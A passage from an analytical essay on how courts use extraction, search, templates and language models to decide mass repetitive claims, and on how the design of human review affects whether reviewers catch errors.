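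OLGA uses these values to assign the appeal to a group, so the grouping depends on facts the judges chose rather than on similar wording. Judges can filter by several values at once. For example, a presiding judge can find all the appeals with the same engine, emissions standard and law firm, and no recall, and hear them on one day. Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Justiz Baden-Württemberg* (2025), a later answer from the ministry, describes these batches as virtual stacks that judges work through one at a time.

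Next to each value, OLGA shows where in the file it appears, so a judge can open the passage and check the value. According to Spoenle, in "quite a few cases" OLGA finds several or contradictory values for the same field and can't place the appeal in a group. It then shows the judge what it found, and the judge decides how to proceed.

Section 522(2) of the German Code of Civil Procedure lets the court reject a manifestly unfounded appeal in writing, without a hearing. The panels wrote templates for these decisions, and OLGA inserts the purchase price, the purchase date, and the mileage at purchase and at the last hearing. This saves copying, but a wrong value can end up in a decision. The parties can see a value once it is in the text, though, and the court must notify the appellant before it rejects an appeal this way, so a lawyer who knows the car's real mileage has a chance to object.

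### New rulings and new fields

In 2023 two courts changed the legal test for diesel claims, and OLGA's list of values no longer covered it. The problem began with a case against Mercedes that a regional court in Ravensburg had referred to the EU Court of Justice. Advocate General Rantos, an adviser to the EU court, raised legal issues that made it risky to keep rejecting appeals by template, so the Stuttgart panels had to cut back that use of OLGA. They could still use it to schedule hearings.

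On 21 March 2023 the EU court ruled that the rules on approving vehicles protect the individual buyer as well as the public. The German Federal Court of Justice applied this ruling on 26 June and held that a buyer can claim compensation even if the manufacturer did not act intentionally. The buyer keeps the car and receives the "differential damage", the difference between the car's price and its lower actual value, which the court set at 5% to 15% of the price.

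A buyer may have no damage left if the car has held its value and has been driven a long way. The panels therefore had to know what each car was now worth. Commercial databases give this residual value, but they require the date of first registration, the current mileage and the chassis number. Some of this information was hard for software to find in the files, and some was missing. The panels agreed on a standard order to request it from the parties, and the project team began connecting OLGA to a database.

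No damage remains if the car's residual value *R* plus the value *U* of the use the buyer has had from it is at least the purchase price *P*. Suppose the court calculates *U* by spreading the price evenly over the distance the car could still be expected to cover when the buyer bought it. The table applies this to an invented car with an expected life of 250,000 km, first with the correct values and then with one zero missing from the mileage at purchase.

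| | Correct values | One zero missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Mileage at purchase | 20,000 km | 2,000 km |
| Mileage now | 135,000 km | 135,000 km |
| Distance driven by the buyer | 115,000 km | 133,000 km |
| Expected distance left at purchase | 230,000 km | 248,000 km |
| Value of use | €15,000 | €16,089 |
| Residual value | €14,000 | €14,000 |
| Use plus residual value | €29,000 | €30,089 |
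| Damage left | Yes | No |

The missing zero moves the appeal into the group that the court can reject without a hearing. A judge who opens the passage with the mileage will notice the mistake at once, but one who looks only at the result will see a total slightly above the price, which is normal for a car that has held its value.

In 2024 the panels tried the new procedure on their oldest appeals, choosing those where the known values suggested no damage was left. They limited the trial to 100 appeals per panel to avoid overloading the court's offices or the lawyers. They considered the trial a success and gradually extended the procedure to all pending appeals. Where some damage remains, OLGA can calculate it with the judges' formulas, and the court can send the parties the figure as a basis for a settlement.

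### From 28,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000

Of more than 28,000 diesel appeals filed in Stuttgart, fewer than 5,000 were left in autumn 2025. Spoenle credits the extended use of OLGA with helping the panels reduce the backlog quickly. That is plausible, but the figures cannot show how much of the reduction was due to OLGA.

The figure of 28,000 is a total over several years, not the size of the backlog. The backlog in 2023 was more than 13,000, so the fall that OLGA could have helped with is smaller than the headline figures suggest. The Federal Court of Justice had also settled the main legal question, which would have let the panels decide appeals faster with or without software. New diesel cases in the lower courts fell rapidly in 2025, leaving less to appeal. The four panels also specialised in diesel appeals and shared standard texts, which helps even without AI. Separating these effects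 would require comparing Stuttgart with an appeal court that had similar cases and no OLGA, or at least counting how many appeals ended in withdrawal, settlement or rejection in each period.

The account also comes from people involved in the project. The ministry's 2023 answer quotes the judge responsible for OLGA at the court, and several of the quotes appear almost word for word in Spoenle's article. The ministry called OLGA a success because judges estimated that it greatly reduced the time they needed to work out what was in dispute, and that the backlog would otherwise take many years to clear. Judges who use a tool every day can readily tell whether it saves them work, but they are less likely to notice errors they have missed.

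Spoenle writes that the judge always verifies the facts and checks OLGA's results, but doesn't report how often the extracted values are wrong or how often judges open the linked passages. CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2025), written by AI advisers to the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, lists OLGA among its promising applications. It also recommends making evaluations of AI tools public before courts deploy them. Such an evaluation of OLGA could take fairly little work. Two people could fill in the fields by hand for a few hundred appeals and compare their answers with OLGA's.

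### Errors in extracted values

How easily a reviewer can find a wrong value depends on the type of error. The examples below come from the diesel appeal above and from Alder's claim against Ms Ruiz.

| Error | Example | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread value | 20,000 km becomes 2,000 km | Open the linked passage |
| Value in the wrong field | The software enters the charge-off date as the date of last payment | Open the linked passage and read the text around it |
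| Missed value | The software overlooks the charge-off balance | Notice the empty field |
| Correct copy of a false statement | The software copies the mistyped year from Alder's complaint | Compare the value with another document |

A link to the source does not help with the last kind of error. If the reviewer of Ms Ruiz's file clicks on the date of last payment, she arrives at the complaint, which does contain the date 9 March 2022, so the link appears to confirm the wrong date. OLGA's practice of reporting contradictory values is more useful here, because software that also checked the account statement would find 2021 there and 2022 in the complaint, and could show the reviewer both.

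The software can report a contradiction between two dates only if it finds both. Suppose 1,000 files each contain one true and one false date of last payment, and the software finds any given date 90% of the time, independently of the other. It will find both dates in 810 files and report a contradiction. In ten files it will find neither and leave the field empty, which should also make the reviewer look. It will find only the true date in 90 files and only the false date in the remaining 90. When it finds only the false date, the reviewer will see a single date with a working link and no warning, and she can catch the error only by looking for the true date in the statement herself.

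High accuracy per value can also make a whole file seem more reliable than it is. The eight OLGA values named so far for grouping and templates range from the engine to the mileage at the last hearing. If software got each of them right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, about one file in thirteen would contain at least one wrong value. Many of these errors would not affect the outcome, but a reviewer can't know which ones do without looking at them.

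The justice ministry concluded from its experience with OLGA and other tools that specialised systems are worth the effort. According to its 2025 answer, they need less training data than general systems, give more accurate and predictable results, make errors easier to trace and carry less risk of invented content. The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026) similarly recommend that courts start using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on narrow tasks they can test, such as extracting the date and author of each brief in a file. They reason that a conventional calculation program that passes a test can be expected to work in the next case too, but a language model cannot, because its answers are hard to predict.

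### Errors in summaries

A summary can be wrong because it includes something that is not in the file, such as a payment plan that Ms Ruiz never agreed to. It can also distort what is in the file, for example by stating as fact that she owes $3,180 when Alder's complaint only alleges it. A reviewer can find both kinds of error by comparing the summary with its sources, which is quicker if each sentence has a link to its source, like the citations in the Default Assistant, the software that Worledge and colleagues tested.

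Omissions are harder to find. Suppose a ten-sentence summary of Ms Ruiz's 55-page file takes the date of her last payment from the complaint and leaves out the account statement. Every sentence matches its source. A reviewer who follows all ten links will find no error, because she is checking only the summary's precision. Leaving out the statement is a failure of recall, which she can discover only by reading the pages that the summary doesn't link to.

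A list of fields also leaves things out. If OLGA's list had no field for settlements, its table would not show that a buyer had already settled with the manufacturer. But the gap is the same in every file, and anyone can see it by reading the list. When the Federal Court of Justice changed the test, the Stuttgart judges could compare the new law with their list and add the missing fields. Free-form summaries may mention a settlement in one file and omit one in the next, so finding no omissions in ten files is weak evidence that the eleventh has none.

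German judges have long used a table called a *Relation* to set out what each side claims about the same point. Courts in Munich and Kiel are testing software that produces such tables from the parties' briefs. If the claimant says that a flight arrived four hours late and the cell for the airline's answer is empty, the reviewer can check whether the airline failed to respond to that point or the software missed its response. A prose summary would probably not mention the gap.

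Automation bias makes omissions from a summary more serious. The court presidents distinguish two forms of this bias: people may follow a recommendation despite having information against it, or they may miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. A reviewer who works from a summary is exposed to the second form. The court presidents add that the danger grows where people routinely make many similar decisions, as is normal with repetitive claims.

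Even so, the court presidents do not object to summaries in principle. They argue that a judge can use one to prepare a judgment without making the decision opaque, even though nobody can see how the language model arrived at its wording. They are right about transparency, since the judge still has to give reasons that the parties can read and challenge. That requirement offers less protection against omissions, because a judge can give clear and honest reasons without knowing what the summary left out.

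Brazil's labour courts introduced a chatbot called ChatJT in March 2025, which can search their past decisions and read the files of pending cases. By November it had more than 26,000 users, who had built nearly 17,000 assistants for particular tasks and shared 429 of them with colleagues. Ferrari reports in *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI* that the three most used assistants include the Legal Summary Assistant, one that finds case law and one that drafts headnotes. Use of ChatJT is voluntary, so people presumably find it helpful, but these figures don't show whether the summaries are complete. Drafting headnotes is safer than summarising case files, because a headnote condenses a decision the court has already made. The judge who reviews it knows the decision and is likely to notice if its main point is missing. A reviewer who hasn't read a case file lacks the knowledge to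 check its summary in this way.

According to Baden-Württemberg's justice ministry, judges spend considerably more time working out the facts and the dispute from the file than making the decision. The ministry is therefore developing StruKI, a system meant to structure and summarise court files of all kinds, with €9 million in federal money for StruKI and some smaller AI tools. It commissioned two feasibility studies, one with social-court judges in Ulm and one with judges at the Karlsruhe regional court. In April 2025 the ministry expected a first version with limited functions by early 2026, but in their April 2026 list of projects, the court presidents note only that the state plans to continue the work.

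### Highlighting as an alternative

Software can also mark the important passages in a document without changing the text. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) compared highlighting with summaries in an experiment with 206 law students. Highlighting reduced the time students took by about 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time.

The summaries may have failed to save time because the students who received them did not trust them enough to skip the original, and so read both. People who trusted the summaries more would have finished sooner but missed whatever the summaries left out. Highlighting partly avoids this trade-off. The reader can still miss an important sentence that the software did not mark, but it stays on the page, and she may see it as she moves between marked passages.

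The result is early. It comes from students rather than court staff who have handled a hundred similar files, and language models have improved a great deal since 2024. Better summaries might well save time today. But if they do so because reviewers stop opening the file, reviewers may miss important facts that the summary leaves out. A study would have to plant such facts in the file to detect this, because a quality measure that covers only facts in the summary would not count the ones reviewers missed.

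### FRAUKE and MAKI

Air-passenger claims seem well suited to extraction because many depend on a few values, such as the flight number and the scheduled and actual arrival times. Frankfurt's local court, which handles claims from Germany's largest airport, developed FRAUKE (Frankfurter Urteilskonfigurator elektronisch) with IBM in 2022. FRAUKE is meant to extract the data from the documents and use them to offer the judge suitable text modules for the judgment. Spoenle mentions it as a current initiative, but the court presidents list it as a completed demonstrator. It therefore showed that the approach was feasible, but the list includes no results on its accuracy or the time it saved.

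MAKI (AI assistance in mass proceedings) is still in development. Lower Saxony leads the project with the software company SINC and the University of Göttingen as partners, and several other states have joined. The regional courts in Hildesheim and Osnabrück are testing it, and Baden-Württemberg plans to take part in a test on air-passenger claims. MAKI combines the two methods, since it is supposed to summarise files as well as structure them and set their contents side by side. An evaluation should therefore report separately how often its extracted values are wrong and how often its summaries omit something that matters, because a single accuracy figure would hide the errors that reviewers are least able to find.

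The local court in Cologne already regularly uses a much simpler tool. It uses an ordinary search function, without AI, to recognise air-passenger claims in PDF files and copy the parties' names and addresses into the court's case system, so staff no longer have to type them in. Mistakes in an address can still matter, but the tool does not handle the facts on which the claim depends.

In April 2025 Baden-Württemberg's justice ministry wrote that it expected MAKI eventually to be able to propose specific decisions to a panel of judges, based on that panel's own earlier rulings. However, it said it was not pursuing such systems and would decide later whether to adopt MAKI.

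## Producing the proposed decision

Once the software has grouped a claim and filled in its facts, it can propose an outcome. In some courts, the software selects and completes a template that a person wrote in advance for that type of case. Other systems recommend an outcome and give reasons. The newest use a language model to draft the full decision for each claim.

For example, a template might address whether Alder sued Ms Ruiz in time with the sentence "The claimant filed within four years of the last payment", which would appear unchanged in all 400 decisions in the batch. A recommendation might read "Grant: last payment 9 March 2022, filed June 2025". A language model might write a paragraph that describes the history of the account, cites the statute and mentions that Ms Ruiz stopped paying in March 2022.

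All three are wrong, because she stopped paying a year earlier. The template gives no date, so the reviewer has to remember that the sentence depends on one. The other two give a date, so she knows what to check. But the language model's paragraph reads as if somebody had studied the file, so she may be less inclined to open it.

### How Radar finds similar appeals

The state court of Minas Gerais, in south-eastern Brazil, receives about 17,000 new lawsuits a day at first instance and 1,500 appeals, according to its outgoing president in Estado de Minas' *Um balanço da gestão à frente do segundo maior tribunal do Brasil* (2026). He also said that budget limits prevented the court from expanding its structure to match.

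The court began developing software for this problem in 2012. An early system, Ágil, compares the number of new cases in each district with the normal number and flags unusual increases. Vilela, the court's first vice-president at the time, explains in *A racionalização procedimental como instrumento de melhoria da gestão judiciária* that this was not enough. He wanted a tool that could search the text of the documents as well as the data on the cover of the file, which led to the development of Radar.

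Radar is essentially a search engine. It runs on Elasticsearch, a database that keeps an index of which documents contain which words, so it doesn't have to read every file for each search. *Inteligência artificial e decisão judicial* (Carneiro and Santos, 2021) describes how Radar works, based on documents from the court. The user types in the subject of a case, and Radar lists similar cases in order of relevance. The user can then narrow the list by type of case, similarity, period or judge. The search works despite spelling mistakes, and quotation marks restrict it to an exact word.

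The court's documentation gives the words *rompimento* and *barragem* (the failure of a dam) as an example search. This search could return both a claim by the family of someone who died in the flood and a claim by a household that had no running water for a week. These claims don't belong in the same batch, so someone still has to decide which cases raise the same legal question.

### The session of 7 November 2018

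On 7 November 2018 the court's 8th Civil Chamber used Radar to decide many appeals at once. *A (in)constitucionalidade da aplicação da inteligência artificial no processo decisório* (Mattar and Martins, 2020) gives the number as 280, citing the court's website. Vilela writes that the panel decided "some hundreds" of cases together in less than a second.

The appeals raised two questions that the superior courts had already answered. The STJ had ruled that public prosecutors may sue for medicine or treatment on behalf of named patients. The STF had ruled that temporary staff whom a public body hired in breach of the Constitution are entitled only to their wages for the time they worked and to the deposits in their severance fund. The panel applied these rulings in a standard vote (a vote is the written opinion on which a Brazilian appeal panel decides). Themis, the appeal judges' case-management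 software, then copied the vote into every case.

The figure of less than a second, which has helped make the session famous, measures only the act of judgment. Someone had to write the standard vote and select the appeals beforehand. At the Los Angeles attorneys' four minutes per file, one person would need almost 19 hours to look through 280 appeals. The panel's staff may well have spent that long on them, or they may have relied on the search results. Neither Vilela nor Mattar and Martins report what the judges had read before they voted, so nobody can tell whether the files were reviewed carefully before the vote or not read at all.

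A reviewer could miss a wrong outcome. Suppose that in one of the medicine cases the municipality argued that the prosecutor had no right to sue, and also that the patient had already received the medicine. The standard vote answers the first argument correctly but doesn't mention the second. The same text is complete for the other appeals, which didn't raise the second argument, so a reviewer who reads only the vote can't tell that it is incomplete here. OLGA's templates contain the price and mileage of the car, which a lawyer can check, but a vote that the software copies unchanged contains no such details.

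Still, these were appeals, so unlike in a default case, lawyers or prosecutors could object if the vote had ignored one of their arguments.

### Is a copied vote constitutional?

Mattar and Martins argue that deciding cases through Radar violates the Brazilian Constitution. They say judging requires looking closely at the individual case and using the sources of law that the statute lists for cases that legislation doesn't cover, namely analogy, custom and general principles. They add that the Constitution obliges judges to give reasons, which must explain why the losing side's arguments failed. Otherwise that side's right to be heard would mean little.

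They believe that a machine can't meet this last requirement because it calculates without understanding. They support this with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about someone who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without knowing the language. They conclude that if a machine decides a case, nobody has really given reasons, and the court has delegated a power it may not delegate. They don't object to AI as an aid, and they accept that the Constitution guarantees legal certainty and proceedings of reasonable length, which both support using such tools.

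The argument about understanding doesn't fit what happened in 2018. Mattar and Martins themselves write that one of the court's judges drafts the standard vote, so the reasons came from a person. Vilela lists finding the applicable precedent as something Radar would do in the future, which suggests that people also matched the appeals to the two rulings. The software found the appeals and copied the text, which even someone who believes that no machine will ever understand law could accept.

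The argument about sources of law is also weak here, because analogy, custom and principles apply where legislation is silent, and the superior courts had already settled the law in these cases.

The objection that each case needs a close look is much harder to answer, and it has little to do with AI. It would be just as strong if a clerk had copied the same vote by hand into 280 appeals that nobody had read. Reasons that justify a decision in one appeal justify the same decision in another only if the two appeals are alike, so somebody has to check.

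Vilela's article predates this criticism but presents the court's side of the argument. The Code of Civil Procedure requires courts to keep their case law uniform, and people with the same dispute should get the same answer whichever judge hears it. He therefore argues that machines should do the repetitive work, leaving people free to focus on cases that are not repetitive and those where the interpretation of the law needs revision. He adds that human presence will always be necessary. Carneiro and Santos likewise describe Radar as dependent on human supervision, and note that a judge can follow the reasoning of earlier decisions and make whatever changes the new case needs.

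This is a good argument for standard votes, but it assumes that the cases have been sorted correctly. If the court saves its human attention for unusual cases, a case that the search wrongly lists as ordinary won't get any.

The court has continued in this direction. In *Pandemia, Judiciário e o pulo do sapo*, Morais (2020), then its president, praised Radar for making collective virtual judgment possible. Vilela has since moved to the STJ. Estado de Minas' *Mundo jurídico* (2026) reports that the number of appeals in his chambers there has fallen from 30,000 to 2,000, with some help from automation, and that he told a meeting of Minas Gerais judges to use AI as a tool and not as a substitute. The president who left office in 2026 said that a human would make the final decision. A human also made the final decision in November 2018, but it was a single decision covering hundreds of appeals.

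### Prometea's questions

Prometea, a system from Buenos Aires, generated recommended outcomes with reasons for them. The city's public prosecutor's office introduced it in 2017 with a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires. The office gives the city's highest court a legal opinion on many of the court's cases, and the judges are free to disagree. Many of these cases were repetitive, such as disputes over housing assistance.

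The user gave Prometea a case number, by voice or keyboard. The software looked up the lower courts' rulings in the case, compared them with earlier cases and selected the kind of opinion the office had given in similar ones. It prompted the user for any further details required, then produced an opinion with reasons, which a lawyer could edit before a prosecutor signed it.

A reviewer can check more here than with a bare template: whether the precedents exist, whether they support the outcome and whether the description of the case is accurate. The weak point is the answers the user gave to the software's questions. In an invented example, a woman asks for housing assistance for her family, and the software asks whether anyone in the household has a disability. The lawyer answers no, because the medical certificate is in an annex he has not opened. Prometea then selects an opinion for families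 without a disabled member. The reasons are sound, the precedents are real and the outcome follows from them, but they do not apply to this family.

A second person reviewing this opinion would find the mistake only by opening the annex or seeing the question and the answer. If the lawyer who gave the answer also reviews the opinion, he will probably repeat the mistake. Printing the questions and answers at the top of the opinion would help a second reviewer but would hardly help the lawyer who gave the answer.

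Prometea became known abroad partly through a claim, which appears to come from press coverage in 2018, that judges had approved all 33 of its first proposals. The judges of the court that received the opinions saw texts that the prosecutor's office had already reviewed and signed, so the count leaves out any corrections its lawyers had made.

### Drafts by language models

A language model can draft a decision on any file without a template for that type of case, which makes it useful for claims that don't quite fit a standard decision. But because each text is new, the reviewer has to check all of it. If a court uses a template for 400 claims, someone can check the wording once and then only the values in each file, whereas a language model would produce 400 different texts to check.

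Brazilian courts use language models for different parts of a decision. MARIA, which the STF launched in December 2024, drafts headnotes and the reports that open Brazilian rulings. These reports summarize the dispute and the proceedings so far. MARIA also prepares a first analysis of some complaints alleging that a lower court disregarded the STF's authority. The justices still decide the outcome, but a justice who relies on a report that omits an argument may never consider that argument.

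APOIA comes from the federal appeal court in Rio de Janeiro, and other courts can use it too. It applies prepared instructions to the documents in a case, for example to write a summary or a report. Users can also write and share their own instructions. ASSIS, the assistant of Rio de Janeiro's state court, drafts decisions and judgments as well as reports. It can draw on the judge's own earlier rulings so that the draft resembles what the judge would have written.

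That resemblance saves editing, but it may also make errors harder to notice. In a clerk's draft, the judge can see from odd phrasing or a clumsy argument that the clerk did not understand the file. A draft in the judge's own style contains fewer of these signs. For example, if her earlier rulings all concerned credit cards and the new claim concerns a car loan, the draft may still sound exactly like her.

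Judges who use language models for repetitive work say that they check the results. For *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, Galf (2026) interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo who moved to a civil court in 2025. He took the job only because he was willing to use AI for what he calls an absurd volume of very repetitive work. He discussed it with his staff before building it into the workflow, and he says he has always insisted that they check everything. But "everything" could mean every sentence of the draft or every document in the file, and only checking the documents would reveal that the draft had left something out.

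A case from Minas Gerais shows that even an obvious error can survive until publication. In February 2026 an appeal panel there acquitted a man accused of raping a 12-year-old girl. Brasil 247's *Voto de desembargador que absolveu réu por estupro de criança*, citing the news site Núcleo, reports that page 45 of the ruling contained an instruction to improve the presentation and reasoning of a paragraph, followed by the paragraph and a rewritten version of it. The court gives its judges access to Google's Gemini and NotebookLM, along with a guide that stresses human supervision.

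This was a criminal appeal, not a repetitive claim, and the instruction only asked for a better paragraph, so it isn't evidence that software chose the outcome. It is evidence of poor proofreading. Anyone who read page 45 attentively would have noticed the stray instruction and the repeated paragraph, yet nobody removed them before the court issued the ruling. The wrong year in Ms Ruiz's file is much harder to notice. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, since rulings without leftover instructions don't make the news.

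The Los Angeles pilot uses a tool called Learned Hand, named after a famous American federal judge. The pilot is limited to certain civil motions, which makes it a fairly safe place to start. Motions usually have a lawyer on the other side, and California judges often publish a tentative ruling before the hearing. If an error in the tool's draft reaches the tentative ruling, the lawyer whose client would lose has a strong reason to look for it, even if she doesn't know that software was involved. Default judgments like Alder's would lack this safeguard.

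### One mistake, 400 times

Human reviewers also make mistakes, but people working separately tend to make them in different files. A mistake in a template affects every claim the template fits. This was already true of the paper forms courts used long before AI, but software makes the problem more serious because it can apply a template to more claims in less time, with fewer people reading them.

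Suppose that a court can either have people decide each of Alder's 400 claims separately, with an independent 2% chance of error on each, or use one template that has a 2% chance of being wrong for all 400. The probabilities are illustrative.

| | Separate decisions | One template |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions on average | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that no decision is wrong | 0.03% | 98% |
| Chance that all 400 are wrong | Practically zero | 2% |
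| Standard deviation of the number of wrong decisions | 2.8 | 56 |

The average is the same, so a court that looked only at expected accuracy would be indifferent between the two. But with separate decisions the court will almost certainly make a few mistakes, while with the template it will usually make none and occasionally get the entire batch wrong. More generally, if *n* decisions each have a probability *p* of being wrong and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, the variance of the number of wrong decisions is

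*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The correlation is 0 in the left-hand column and 1 in the right-hand. Even a small correlation greatly increases the standard deviation in a large batch. With *ρ* at 0.05, it is about 13 for 400 claims, more than four times what it would be if the errors were independent.

A faulty template is usually wrong for only some of the claims. Suppose Alder's template counted the four years from the charge-off instead of the last payment. American card lenders usually charge off an account about six months after the borrower stops paying. The template would therefore be right about claims that Alder filed within four years of the last payment or more than four and a half years after it. It would be wrong about the claims in between, including the one against Ms Ruiz, which Alder filed after four years and three months. It would get her claim wrong even if the software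 had found the correct date in the account statement.

If 20 of the 400 claims fall into this period, the court will wrongly grant 20 default judgments, all in Alder's favour. Tired or hurried reviewers will make some mistakes that favour the claimant and others that favour the defendant, but a faulty rule about time limits always favours the same side. A company that sues thousands of people gains substantial money from such a fault and has little reason to point it out.

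A repeated error at least gives the court many chances to discover it. If a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of noticing the error in each of the 20 files, the chance that someone notices it at least once is 88%. Independence is a generous assumption, however. If one reviewer handles all 20 files and believes that the time limit runs from the charge-off, she will approve every one.

As with misplaced claims in a batch, the number of errors fixed depends on what happens after the discovery. A reviewer who corrects only the file in front of her will fix two of the 20 on average. If she reports the problem to someone who can withdraw the template, the court can fix all 20, provided it has recorded which template it used for each decision and can reopen those it has already signed. With separate human errors, however, finding one doesn't help the court locate the others, so it would have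 to read all 400 files again.

Language models can produce both kinds of error. A shared instruction works much like a template. If a clerk writes an instruction that takes the date of the last payment from the complaint, every draft made with it will repeat whatever mistakes the claimant's lawyers made there. Sharing the instruction spreads the problem further, and staff in Brazil's labour courts already share their ChatJT assistants. But a model can also make a mistake in one file and not the next, even with the same instruction.

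When a reviewer finds a wrong date in a draft, she can't tell right away whether the instruction is at fault or only that draft. She can run the same instruction again on the same file, then on a few similar files whose dates she has looked up herself. If the error recurs, the instruction is probably to blame, and the court needs to look at every decision drafted with it. If it doesn't, correcting this draft is still not enough, because files she hasn't opened yet may contain similar errors.

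## Designing the accept-or-reject step

The design of the screen where a reviewer accepts or rejects a proposal affects how likely she is to notice a wrong date. The design choices include how many claims one click covers, when the proposal appears, what happens if nobody clicks, and how much work it takes to accept or reject. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) note in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that audits of public-sector software usually examine the algorithm and neglect such details.

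### One click for one claim or for 400

The appeal panel in Minas Gerais decided hundreds of appeals in one act, and a reviewer of Alder's batch could approve 400 default judgments with one click. A separate click for each claim would give her 400 occasions to stop and let the court see how long she spent on each one, though she could still click through them all without opening a file.

A court can also split the approval, with the judge approving the shared wording once and the values in each file separately. At 30 seconds per file, comparing one value with its source in all 400 files takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Reviewing every file for four minutes would take almost 27 hours. The shorter check covers only the values the court chose to include. If the court includes the date of last payment but leaves out the chain of title, the check won't catch a missing bill of sale.

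The reviewer also needs a way to remove one claim from a batch and keep the rest. If she can only approve or reject a whole batch of 400, questioning one claim holds up the other 399, and she may approve the doubtful claim to avoid the delay.

### When nobody clicks

A court can set the software to keep an unreviewed claim waiting, to pass it to a colleague after some days, or to treat the proposal as accepted. With the last setting, Alder could win because neither Ms Ruiz nor the court's staff did anything. The court would also count the claim in its statistics as one where the reviewer agreed.

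Waiting is fairly safe in debt cases, where delay mainly hurts a company that bought an old debt. In a benefit dispute, the person waiting may be unable to pay the rent, so it is better to pass the file to a colleague quickly.

Boxes that the software has already ticked have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In Ms Ruiz's file, the software marked every requirement as satisfied. If the reviewer has to untick a box to object, any requirement she never looked at counts as approved. Starting with empty boxes keeps each requirement open until she ticks it, although she may still tick them all out of habit.

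### Judging before or after the proposal

Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. It shows its assessment first, and the official then clicks one button to confirm it or another to modify it. Agudo and colleagues suspected that people who see an assessment first anchor on it, meaning they adjust too little from that starting point. They tested this in two experiments that imitated RisCanvi's buttons.

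In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain, recruited online, each judged three criminal cases. They read seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI. It matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

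One group saw the assessment, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other group gave their judgment before seeing the assessment. The table shows how many people gave the answer that fitted the statements.

| | AI first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Confirming or modifying, AI wrong | 34.2% | 43.2% |
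| Own judgment right in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |

People who made their own judgment before seeing the wrong assessment did much better on that judgment. But when they then saw the assessment and had to confirm or modify it, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, not significantly different from the other group's 34.2%.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong assessment, 15 in the group that saw the AI first and 10 in the other. Subtracting these and the accurate answers leaves 35 and 32 people, respectively, who chose "medium", which also counted as inaccurate. So the AI's error mostly made people unsure. If the screen offers only "grant" and "refuse", an unsure reviewer has to guess. A court can make use of the doubt by adding a third option, such as sending the file to a colleague or asking the claimant for a document.

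The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and used nine cases with clearer statements. People gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, while those who had already seen the AI's answer put it at 28. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. The benefit of judging first disappeared again in the confirm-or-modify step, where 31.3% of those who judged first got all three of these cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. In the cases where the AI was right, seeing its answer first no longer made a significant difference, so the large advantage in the bottom row of the table may not be reliable.

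Other experiments give more support to judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicted the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they predicted both before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues about finding carbohydrates in meals, people who answered first followed wrong advice less often, but still followed it sometimes.

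All of these studies used tasks much shorter than reviewing a legal file. Agudo and colleagues tested laypeople, although they cite earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. The AI in their study was wrong in one case out of three. A court reviewer who sees one wrong proposal in twenty has less reason to doubt the next one, so the experiments may underestimate how often she would simply confirm it.

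Agudo and colleagues conclude that the human should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and another person should settle disagreements. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right on 90% of claims, the system is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. Of 10,000 claims, they will agree on the right outcome in 8,550, agree on the wrong one in 50, and disagree on 1,400. If the person settling disagreements gets 90% of the disputed claims right, the court decides 98.1% of all claims correctly.

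That is better than the 96.1% in the earlier example, where a reviewer checks proposals from a 95% system. But the reviewer has to decide all 10,000 claims without help and a third person has to settle 1,400 of them, so the court saves no time. It is also doubtful that the reviewer and the software are independent in Ms Ruiz's case. If both take the date from the complaint, they will agree, and nobody will send her file to the third person.

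### Schlegel's order of work

*The Order of Work*, by the Louisiana appeal judge Schlegel, proposes a sequence that controls when each tool becomes available. Software first checks that each filing meets deadlines, page limits and procedural rules, and links every citation to its source. No other tool opens until a law clerk or staff member confirms that they have considered the pleadings and completed an initial analysis.

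The next tools organise the case by producing timelines, summaries and a neutral memo that sets out the facts and arguments without a conclusion. The judge, who has also reviewed the record, then discusses the case with the reviewer and decides on a preliminary direction. The drafting tools open only after this decision. Finally, the court uses a model trained on its earlier opinions to check whether the draft conflicts with any of them.

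The software therefore never proposes an outcome before a person has chosen one, which removes the anchor that Agudo and colleagues studied. The final check adds a second opinion, but only on whether the decision is consistent with earlier rulings, not on who should win.

Schlegel reports no test of this sequence, and its first safeguard is weak because a busy clerk can confirm that she did an initial analysis when she didn't. The court could instead have her enter a provisional outcome and the page that supports it. This takes little time if she has read the file and is hard to fake otherwise. The neutral memo can have gaps like any other summary, so the judge needs to have read the record, as Schlegel intends.

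He suggests starting with limited matters such as interlocutory rulings, which settle a point while the case continues. For repetitive claims, the main obstacle is time. If a person finishes analysing each claim before using the tools, the software can save time only on organising and writing, and a default judgment needs little of either.

### The effort of disagreeing

Accepting a proposal often takes one click, while rejecting it takes an explanation. This can change the decision even if the reviewer is conscientious. Let *B* be the number of minutes she would give up to avoid accepting a wrong proposal, and *W* the number she would give up to avoid rejecting a correct one. Rejecting takes *k* minutes longer than accepting. If she weighs these costs consistently, she will reject when the probability that the proposal is wrong exceeds

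(*W* + *k*) / (*B* + *W*)

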